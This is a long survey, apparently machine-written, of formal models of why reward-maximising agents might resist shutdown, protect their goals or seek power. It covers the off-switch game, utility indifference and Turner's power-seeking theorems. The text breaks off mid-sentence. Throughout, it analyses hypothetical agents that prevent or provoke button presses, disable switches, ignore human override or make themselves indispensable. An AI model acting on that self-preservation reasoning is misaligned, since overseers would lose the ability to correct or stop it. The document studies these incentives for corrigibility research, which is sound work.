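# Modelling assumptions behind self-preservation and self-modification in reward-maximising agents

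## The standard model and the argument for self-preservation

In reinforcement learning theory, a reward-maximising agent picks the actions with the highest expected sum of future rewards, given its beliefs. An agent is anything that acts and receives observations, such as a chess program, a robot or a purely theoretical machine. Since the late 2000s, researchers have used models of such agents to ask how a very capable AI system would treat its own off switch, its goals and the channel through which its rewards arrive. In many of these models, the best policy is to avoid shutdown, to stop anyone from altering the agent's goals, or to take control of the reward signal. Each result depends on the modeller's assumptions, which modellers do not always list. The models share a fairly small core, most of which can be described as a loop in which the agent acts and receives observations.

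### The loop

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses the standard model. At each time step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to its environment, and the environment then returns a percept eₜ. A percept consists of an observation, which is whatever the agent sees, and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the string of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and formally the agent is just its policy. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action.

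*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the loop with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The agent submits strings such as "Knight F3" and gets back a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won.

Much of the textbook literature assumes, for convenience, that the next percept depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property) and that the agent can always get from any state to any other (roughly, ergodicity). The general model drops both assumptions. Self-preservation can be studied only without the second, because an agent that is permanently off cannot return to any other state.

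Next comes a way to compare policies. The value of a policy π after a history h is the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

V(h) = E[ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Models use discounting partly because an endless sum of rewards may otherwise be infinite, and two infinite sums are hard to rank. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted sum never exceeds 1/(1−γ). The discount factor also determines how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The first 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight when γ = 0.9, rising to the first 459 steps when γ = 0.99. Some models instead use a horizon of H steps, after which rewards don't count.

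The Q-value of an action is the expected reward of taking it now, plus γ times the value of the situation it leaves the agent in. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so whether it prevents a shutdown depends on whether preventing it has a higher Q-value than letting it happen.

### Agents that know their environment and agents that guess

Calculating an expected sum requires probabilities, and Martin and colleagues compare two standard ways to supply them. In the first, the agent, AIμ, knows the true environment, μ, from the start, so it only has to plan. No built system is like this, but the model is useful because it rules out ignorance of the environment as an explanation for what the agent does, leaving only its motives.

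AIξ does not know which environment it is in. It has a possibly infinite list of candidates and gives each a positive starting weight, called its prior. It predicts with the weighted average of the candidates, the mixture ξ. After every percept it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so candidates that gave the percept a higher probability gain weight relative to the others. Suppose there are two candidates for how a lever behaves. Under one, the lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and under the other with probability 0.2. If the agent starts with equal weights, the first candidate has weight 0.8 after one reward and about 0.94 after two in a row. AIξ chooses actions that maximise expected reward under the mixture. This calculation includes how the weights will change as evidence arrives, so it accounts for the value of experimenting from the start.

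AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the limiting case. Its list contains roughly every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the prior favours simpler environments, in line with Ockham's razor. The candidates are semimeasures, whose probabilities may total less than 1, and this affects the value the agent assigns to death. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, and therefore the Bayes-optimal agent with respect to its prior.

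No algorithm can compute AIXI, so nobody can build it, but theorists still use it as a reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat universal AI, the theory to which AIXI belongs, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI is optimal only by the weights its prior gives to possible environments, so it can reason flawlessly from that prior and still behave badly in its actual environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a known example in which a badly chosen prior can make AIXI follow a fixed policy forever, even a poor one, as long as that policy's true value is not too small.

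### Omohundro's argument

The case for self-preservation is older than most of these theorems, and its best-known statement contains hardly any mathematics. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation, runs through the reasoning in a few minutes. With the unspoken premises written in, it goes like this:

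1. The robot takes the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. The goal concerns the future, namely games that the robot has yet to play.
3. If the robot is off, it plays no more games, and nothing else plays them in its place.
4. The robot can foresee the shutdown, and it has some action that would prevent it.
5. By the goal's own measure, that action costs less than the lost games.

So the robot prevents the shutdown. Its goal doesn't include survival, but staying on helps it achieve its goal in chess, so researchers call this self-preservation instrumental.

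Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later condensed the argument into a single if-then sentence. The logic holds, but the premises can reasonably be disputed, and the later literature states them more explicitly than the original did. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, included the second premise by restricting the argument to agents whose final goal "extends some way into the future". He also noticed a weakness in the third premise. Software can copy itself and switch bodies, so the survival of one particular machine may matter little to a program, provided that something with the same goal carries on. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, partly answered this by arguing that a system with many copies loses less when one is destroyed, but that each copy will usually still protect itself because it is surer of its own commitment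 to the goal than of anyone else's.

The first premise matters most because Omohundro used it to extend his argument from chess robots to systems "of any design". He argued that a system able to improve itself will come to behave as an expected-utility maximiser, as if it gave every outcome a number and picked the action with the highest average. Systems that fall short of this are open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere they like better. Omohundro thought a system that inspects its own design would find such loops and remove them. Bostrom was less sure that it would remove them. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmaker, or that declines to bet, has little to lose from some incoherence and may save effort by leaving it alone. This seems a fair objection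 to the claim about all designs, but it does not apply to the formal models, where the agent maximises expected reward by definition.

The argument for goal preservation is similar. A system's goal guides all its later actions, and the system evaluates those actions by the goal it has now. If its goal changed, it would do less to achieve the present one. For example, a chess robot reprogrammed to play checkers as well would play less chess, so it has reason to resist the reprogramming. Bostrom considered goal preservation more basic than survival for software agents, because an agent that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy.

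Omohundro recognised exceptions to goal preservation from the start. One is a goal that refers to itself. In a contrived example, a system's utility is the length of time its stored utility function is zero, so it does best by rewriting that function. Another exception arises when storing the goal takes so many resources that the system benefits from deleting parts that will probably never matter. An agent in a conflict may also benefit from adopting a desire to retaliate and revealing it to its opponent, which makes its threat credible. Bostrom's overlapping list includes goals adopted to win the trust of trading partners. In 2013 Omohundro added that a defeated system may surrender by accepting a partial change of goals to avoid destruction. He regarded these cases as rare. Those involving other agents do not seem so rare, since most systems deal with other agents, but the basic argument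 still holds where no bargain is available. Everitt and colleagues later proved that agents preserve their goals under certain conditions on how they evaluate their future.

Omohundro wrote about utility functions, which can score any feature of a history, while the agents above maximise reward. Everitt and colleagues treat reward as the special case in which the utility of a history is the last reward received. The self-preservation argument also applies directly to reward maximisers, with future rewards in place of future games.

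### What it means for a model to yield a drive

When theorists say that a model "yields" self-preservation, they mean that the optimal policy under the model's assumptions includes avoiding shutdown. The agent need not fear anything or have any urge to live. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower might resist. He pointed out that filing a tax return serves many human purposes, yet nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

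It also does not follow that any system people build will behave in this way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divided a model universe into regions and let an agent choose the best feasible sequence of actions across all of them. They proved that the agent loses nothing by harvesting resources from a region whose state it does not care about, provided that the harvest yields at least as many resources as it uses. They took this to vindicate Omohundro and Bostrom "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". Martin and colleagues similarly warned that their own agents are incomputable, and that the computable agents people actually build may differ in ways the analysis misses.

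Some critics doubt that the agent model is the right one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports Eric Drexler's view that very capable AI could take the form of an increasingly automated research process, with no component that plans towards a goal of its own. It also reports the reply from Bostrom and the essayist Gwern, who worry that the incentives to turn specialised tools into general agents will be too strong to resist. Whether a given system is a maximising agent is an empirical question, which the theorems cannot settle because they assume such an agent.

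### A break-even price for staying on

A small case shows the whole argument in numbers. An agent earns a reward of r, greater than 0, at every step. It knows that a shutdown is coming which will leave it with 0 from the next step on, for good. It can pay k now, out of its reward, to prevent this. The current step's r arrives either way. If the agent lets the shutdown happen, its value is r. If it pays, its value is

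r − k + γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = r − k + γr/(1−γ)

The second number is larger exactly when

k < γr/(1−γ)

The right-hand side is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent would lose. If r = 1, the agent will give up as much as 1 unit of reward to avoid this loss when γ = 0.5, 9 when γ = 0.9, and 99 when γ = 0.99.

The same calculation applies to an agent that holds a mixture of hypotheses. Suppose it gives weight p to the hypothesis that the shutdown is coming and weight 1−p to the hypothesis that there will be no shutdown. Giving up reward k to prevent the shutdown then achieves nothing with probability 1−p, and the condition becomes k < pγr/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the most reward the agent will give up falls from 9 to 0.9.

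Each symbol in the formula depends on a modelling assumption. The modeller chooses the reward of 0 that the agent gets while off. Only the difference between r and this value matters, so a different value could reduce how much reward the agent would give up to avoid shutdown, or make shutdown attractive. The factor γ/(1−γ) represents the agent's horizon, and an agent with γ = 0 cares only about the current step and gives up nothing. The agent's knowledge of the button enters through p. If its hypotheses contain no off switch, p = 0 and it will not give up any reward to protect one. Using the same r for all later steps assumes a fixed goal, so that the reward the agent will get in a thousand steps is still what it values today. Giving up k guarantees permanent safety only because the agent already knows the consequences of its actions. If it did not know whether this works, it would have to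 rely on its prior or find out by trying, and it could not learn from a failed trial that left it switched off.

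## What being switched off is worth to the agent

The break-even value compares the reward an agent receives while running with the 0 it receives while off. Some modellers choose that 0 explicitly, but AIXI behaves as if being dead gave a reward of exactly 0 even though no one has specified it. Martin and colleagues worked out where this number comes from and found that an agent that avoids death may begin to seek it if the modeller subtracts a constant from every reward, because the value of death stays at 0.

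### Death as missing probability

Suppose one of AIXI's candidate environments, which are semimeasures, gives one percept a probability of 0.7, another 0.2 and all the others 0. The missing 0.1 is the semimeasure loss. AIXI's list has to include such environments because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can separate the programs that define complete probability distributions from those whose probabilities sum to less than 1.

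Martin and colleagues interpret a semimeasure's loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step. If no percept arrives, the policy has no new input and the interaction loop stops. This interpretation can model any sequence of death risks, because for each one there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

The more familiar way to model death is as a state with no exit. Once the agent enters it, the environment returns the same percept whatever the agent does, and the modeller has to give that percept a reward. Martin and colleagues proved that this model agrees with the missing-probability model when the reward is 0 (their Theorem 5). In any environment with missing probability, the modeller can add a "death percept" with reward 0, assign the missing probability to it, and make it repeat forever once it has appeared, without changing the value of any policy. The ordinary percepts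 keep their probabilities, and each new term in the expected sum contains a factor of 0. An agent can therefore take its own death into account without explicitly representing it.

### Moving the zero

Adding the same constant to every reward normally does not change which policy is optimal, because the value of every policy changes by the same amount. This no longer holds when missing probability represents death, because the constant is added only at steps when the agent is alive, while the implicit reward for being dead remains 0.

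Martin and colleagues proved two theorems about AIμ, the agent that knows its environment. In both, an action that brings certain immediate death is worth 0 to the agent. If rewards are never negative, AIμ will not take such an action when some other action is worth more than 0 (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, AIμ takes one, because every non-fatal action is worth less than 0 (Theorem 8).

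In one example, an agent can either live for three more steps, with an undiscounted reward of 0.5 at each, or die at once.

| Rewards | Value of living | Value of dying now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per step alive, 0 when dead | 1.5 | 0 | live |
| 1 subtracted while alive, still 0 when dead | −1.5 | 0 | die |
| 1 subtracted throughout, so −1 per step when dead | −1.5 | −3 | live |

The second and third agents get identical rewards while alive. They differ only in whether the modeller also shifted the reward for being dead, yet one of them chooses death. Martin and colleagues therefore describe the reward range as a parameter of self-preservation. Death is the worst outcome for the agent when rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best when they run from −1 to 0.

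An agent whose rewards are never negative may still risk death, because the first theorem covers only certain death. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which one action safely earns 1, while the other offers 2 but half the time kills the agent before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. At the same odds, it would take the risk for any reward above 3.

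Martin and colleagues wondered whether designers could use the reversal as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, which might stop it from improving itself into something far more dangerous. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one does not rely on a condition that the agent must not violate, which a clever agent may find a way round. They conceded that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that a safe means of self-destruction would be hard to design. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends a later version, in which a system that worked out how to escape human control would use its freedom to shut itself down.

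*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raises the main worry about agents that value being off more than being on. An agent like this that can't reach its own shutdown button may do something harmful so that people press it. Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, but it does follow from the same arithmetic. If being off is worth more than being on, the agent will act to get itself switched off, and its reward need not account for harm to anyone else.

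### What an agent learns from surviving

AIξ and AIXI, unlike AIμ, have to estimate from experience how dangerous their environment is. Their experience is biased because they only observe histories in which they are still alive.

Suppose an agent divides its belief equally between two environments. In the risky one, it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. The safe one is the same except that the percept probabilities are scaled up to add to 1, so the agent never dies. Each step the agent survives multiplies its odds on the risky environment by 0.9. The probability it assigns to that environment falls to about 26% after 10 steps and about 0.5% after 50. Its estimate of its chance of dying at the next step therefore falls from 5% to 2.6% and then to 0.05%, even if it is in the risky environment, where the true chance is still 10%.

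Martin and colleagues proved more generally that the weight of a risky environment relative to its safe counterpart never rises, whatever the history (Theorem 10). Only the agent's own death could count as evidence for the risky environment, and the agent cannot update after it dies. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at each step tends to 0 as it keeps surviving, whatever the true chance (Theorem 11). The proof of Theorem 11 depends on AIXI's particular prior and does not carry over to every AIξ.

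The false confidence covers only what the agent has done. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. They give the example of an agent that can always take a safe action or jump off a cliff to certain death, and that never jumps. The risky environment and its safe counterpart predict the same percepts along the history the agent experiences, so no evidence moves weight from one to the other. The agent may go on believing indefinitely that a jump would kill it.

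This affects the off-switch problem through the probability p in the break-even formula. An agent that has worked for years beside people who could have pressed the switch at any moment, but never did, comes to assign a low probability to a press and will give up little to prevent one. An agent that has always kept away from the switch retains its original estimate of the danger. A designer could hardly rely on a low estimate to keep an agent cooperative, because the estimate may jump when the agent first sees an operator reach for the switch, which is unlike the experience that produced it.

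### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death. It may only mean that a candidate program has stopped making predictions. On their alternative reading, the missing 0.1 stands for ignorance, and the candidate represents a set of probability distributions that each divide the 0.1 differently among possible continuations. The agent then needs a rule for choosing actions based on the whole set. They studied the Choquet integral, a way of averaging utilities when probabilities don't add up. Here it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so an agent that maximises it assumes the worst about whatever it doesn't know.

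When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst way to fill the gap is with a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter proved that assuming this worst case gives AIXI's standard value. An AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1 therefore acts the same way whether the gap means death or means that the agent does not know what follows and assumes the worst.

The two readings give different results with other reward ranges. In the three-step example with rewards from −1 to 0, the pessimistic agent values the gap at −3, so it prefers to stay alive, which is worth −1.5. Subtracting a constant from every reward no longer changes its choice, because the worst case falls by the same amount. In the perilous environment, the readings disagree in the other direction. The only rewards there are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation after a loss is a reward of 1 at every later step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3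 and the safe policy 1, so the agent takes the gamble that it declined when the gap meant death.

The environment is the same in all these results, which differ only in how they interpret a technical defect in the agent's beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and do not claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance. Another option is to drop the candidates that make no prediction and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The agent would then have no missing probability to interpret, and death could enter only as an explicit state with an explicit reward. That seems better for studying shutdown in any case, since a machine that is off still exists and somebody may turn it on again.

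### An agent that is unsure what it should maximise

In all these models the agent knows its goal, and being off is worth a definite amount of it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave up that assumption. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what it is. It is considering an action worth U to her, where 0 is the value of being off. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

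- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the button when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. A robot that relies on its own judgement can do no better than the larger of its average estimate and 0. The gain from deferring is

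E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative. It is above 0 whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 to the agent on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting at once, which equals the expected harm the human prevents.

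This result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. Uncertainty alone would not produce it, because an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward function may as well replace the whole distribution with its average and behave as if it were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human's decision with a random failure such as a lightning strike. If the robot shuts down with a fixed probability unrelated to U, waiting yields a mixture of U and 0, which can't beat the better of the two. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) similarly argues that the case for resisting human override applies to agents that treat their goal as settled and regard human intervention as interference without corrective value.

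Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy reading of the human's preference, and varied how uncertain the robot was. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robot less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from, so a designer can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible.

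### When the human errs or knows less

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever is at stake. In the example, waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1−ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

Acting at once is still worth 2, so the robot gains nothing by waiting when ε reaches 0.4. At that point the human is wrong as often as the robot would be if it went ahead. A robot that is 95% sure of a good outcome gains only 0.5 by waiting, even if the human never errs, and it will not wait for a human who errs more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of U has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. The incentive to defer therefore weakens as the robot becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

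A fixed error rate is crude, since people tend to get obvious cases right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a human whose probability of allowing the action, π(U), rises smoothly with U, so that most of her mistakes concern small stakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |m| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her overrides depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random. Their example of a negative sum is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

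Later authors have argued over how to model a fallible human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game in which chance first decides the rules. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that it is artificial to model an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. Real people presumably fall somewhere between that extreme and perfect judgement, and the robot's incentive to let itself be switched off depends on where they fall.

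A robot that knows something a human doesn't may do better not to wait for her decision, even if she is perfectly rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant helps a person delete files. She knows which of two versions of the operating system she has, and the assistant has an observation that she cannot see, which makes four equally likely cases. If the assistant always waits, she does best to switch it off on version 1.0 and let it run its code on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Under the best joint policy, the assistant sometimes runs the code without waiting, and the average rises to 7/4. Both players have the same payoff, and neither makes a mistake. She stops the assistant on version 1.0 because the code does harm there on average and she cannot tell when it would help.

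Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out a further limitation of their model, which is that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

The robot might also prefer not to learn. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts that AI agents would meet these conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse evidence because it could be misleading. Agents with imprecise probabilities, such as Wyeth and Hutter's pessimist, may also refuse it. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so a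 sensible agent should allow that it might update wrongly. Neth argues that if the agent gives this any probability, however small, there is some situation in which refusing free information has higher expected utility.

Neth's other objection is that communication may be unreliable. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and its estimate of her utility is uniformly distributed from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Rob always hears her answer correctly. If her answer is reversed with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so its advantage disappears when ε reaches about 1.2%. This may matter more in practice than the doubts about Good's theorem, because a confident assistant gains so little from asking that almost any defect outweighs the gain.

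### When the robot's uncertainty leaves out the truth

The argument so far assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right question. Soares and colleagues, writing before the off-switch game appeared, warned that it might not be. Their example is an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction but which is unsure how to do so. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because their complaints bear on what its goal should be, which it regards as settled.

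*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a similar failure. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework that includes the off-switch game. The robot can take a route worth 2 − 52θ to the human or a safe route worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. If θ is 1, the first route is worth −50 to her. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns the minus sign into a plus. A faulty robot expects at least 2 from the first route whatever θ is, so it takes that route regardless of what she tells it about θ, and it ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. These games lower the human's average result by 2.5, and since she can never win more than 2 in a game, she loses on average whatever she does.

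The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as its designers intended, but not about the sign. Carey argues that people want a shutdown button precisely for when everything else has gone wrong, including the robot's account of its own uncertainty. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can direct healthy robots to the safe route and stop the faulty ones, which gives an average of 0.9. This works until the robot finds a path that avoids the states where the button works.

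*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) studied robots that had a wrong list of the features people care about. Robots with features missing from the list obeyed less than they should, and robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more. It is therefore safer for a designer who has to guess to include too many features than too few, though this would not have helped with Carey's sign error.

### Paying the agent to be indifferent

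Indifference methods try to remove the incentive to resist shutdown without requiring the agent to doubt its goal. The designers add a compensating reward that the agent receives when somebody presses the off switch, set so that being switched off is worth as much to it as staying on. According to the Arbital entry *Utility indifference*, the agent should then keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself, and should try neither to stop people from pressing it nor to get them to press it.

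Soares and colleagues showed why the reward that compensates the agent for being switched off has to be accurate. Their agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards it for shutting down after a press. Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can interfere to lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but interfering either way reduces the value of normal operation to 9.

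If the reward for shutting down is 4, the agent gets 7 on average by doing nothing and 8.5 by interfering to prevent a press. If the reward is 16, it gets 13 on average by doing nothing and 15.3 by provoking a press. It leaves the button alone only when the shutdown reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range narrows as the agent loses less reward by interfering, and if it loses none, only a shutdown reward of exactly 10 works. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures and proposed setting the shutdown reward equal to the most the agent could get in normal operation.

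Goals often change partway through a task, and a compensating reward can address that too. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It soon gives wristbands to teenagers too, because this brings it more reward at the bar. To prevent this, the robot receives a corrective reward when it changes jobs, which cancels whatever it stood to gain from the extra wristbands. It then checks guests as if the bar did not exist, and later serves drinks as if that had been its only job. A related method fixes the agent's reward at a constant whenever a certain event occurs. If the agent can't affect the event's probability, it then acts as though the event could never happen. Some ordinary learning algorithms come close to this by accident. Everitt and colleagues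 note that Q-learning in effect ignores the possibility that somebody will change its policy, because it estimates the Q-value of each action on the assumption that it will always act optimally later.

An indifferent agent has no reason to preserve the arrangement. The paper on indifference methods acknowledges that an agent which deleted its own corrective reward would expect neither to gain nor to lose by it. As a result, Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control*, such an agent need not maintain equipment used only for shutdown or make sure that it receives the correct instruction. It may also build helper agents that ignore the button.

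In Carey's earlier model, a small difference in reward can decide whether the robot avoids its shutdown button. Suppose that on reaching the button it receives all the reward it would otherwise have earned from that point on. It will then avoid going round the button if doing so slightly reduces its reward, but will go round if doing so brings a small gain. Such a gain may well exist, for instance if the robot can use the parts of the shutdown mechanism for something else. The designers could instead adjust the reward for reaching the button continuously so that every route is worth exactly the same, but then the robot's preferences no longer determine what it does. If it breaks ties by asking the human, it has to ask her whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which removes most of the benefit of an autonomous machine.

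Carey and Everitt also discuss a refinement called causal indifference. The agent evaluates its actions as if they could not influence the human's instruction, so it has no reason to steer that instruction. It still prepares to carry out whichever instruction arrives and avoids building helpers that would disobey. However, it still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, so she may give the wrong instruction.

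Researchers disagree about whether any design can meet all the requirements together. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims that one agent design does, including the requirement that any successor it builds should also shut down. The proof requires several formal conditions, a starting goal that contains no incentive tied to the shutdown button, and physical safeguards in the agent's construction. By contrast, *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Carey and Everitt surveyed the earlier proposals and concluded that no algorithm yet gave a system the incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

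Carey and Everitt's own alternative is based on the agent's behaviour. They require an agent to shut down when told to, and to make sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for her. An agent could meet both requirements and still be almost impossible to turn off, because it can make itself indispensable. If a hospital's power supply came to depend on it, for example, a sensible operator would not shut it down. Carey and Everitt therefore also require caution, which means that shutting the agent down must never leave the human with an expected utility below a neutral level.

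## How far ahead the agent looks and which goals it might have

The calculations so far start from a particular reward function, or from a robot's beliefs about one. Omohundro and Bostrom made the broader claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Testing this requires a definition of "almost any", and several theorists have supplied one by supposing that the goal is picked at random. Their results range from a strong tendency to avoid shutdown to none at all. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how many choices the agent still has if it survives, and how much it cares about rewards that arrive much later.

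### Measuring power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses Markov decision processes with a finite set of states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent can see which state it is in, and its reward R(s) depends only on that state. The paper keeps the states and transitions fixed and varies the rewards.

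The main example is a small map. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state, which represents shutdown and which it can never leave. The room on the left has two states, one where the agent can stay forever and one that it can only pass through. The room on the right also has two states, and the agent can stay in either. It can't return to the start from either room.

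Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by finding the best policy for each reward function and averaging the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for R, and the average is over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average per step.

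Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, because the agent gets that state's reward forever. Either state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws, because the agent can stay in whichever has the higher reward. The left-hand state where the agent can stay has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9. This is lower than 2/3 because the agent can collect the other state's reward only on every second step.

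These figures depend on the distribution. If the only possible reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a statement that would hold whatever distribution the modeller starts with.

### What "most" counts

Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function as the set of functions produced by reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. With four states and rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, the orbit has 24 members. They say that one action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if in every orbit the first action is optimal for at least as many members as the second. They count distributions over reward functions in the same way.

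The proof relies on a symmetry. In the small map, the right-hand side contains a copy of the left. Relabelling the states on the left as states on the right turns every pattern of visits available on the left into one available on the right. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right strictly better. Each function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so functions favouring left never outnumber those favouring right in any orbit. On the right, the agent can also settle in the second state, and because of this extra option, more functions favour right than left in some orbits.

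This result holds for every γ, but the patterns have to match exactly, including the timing of each visit, and few realistic environments are so regular. Turner and colleagues proved another theorem for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Rewards received on the way to an end state do not affect this average, so only the end states (and the cycles the agent can repeat forever) have to match. Given any one end state, the agent ends up somewhere else for most reward functions, provided that it can reach at least two others. An agent cannot leave shutdown once it enters, so an average-reward agent that tends not to end up there also tends never to enter it.

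Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, with the usual score replaced by arbitrary rewards. If the player is about to meet a ghost on the left, going right is better under most reward functions. The theorem covers only that immediate death, because dying later leaves a different final screen, which is a different end state in the model.

### Counting end states

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on, and if it stays on it can later settle in any of three other end states. Suppose also that the agent maximises only its long-run average reward, and that the rewards of all four end states, including shutdown, are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4, whatever the shape of the distribution.

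The probability is 1/2 if staying on leads to one end state, 1/11 if it leads to ten, and about 0.1% if it leads to a thousand.

The horizon matters because a running agent usually needs time to get where it wants to go. Suppose shutdown takes effect at once, but an agent that stays on has to pass through L intermediate states before it can settle. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Measured as a weighted average per step, shutdown is worth its own reward, s. Staying on is worth a mixture, with weight 1−γ^L on the intermediate rewards, which average 1/2, and weight γ^L on the best of the three end states, which averages 3/4. A uniform draw exceeds a number x between 0 and 1 with probability 1−x, so shutdown is best with probability

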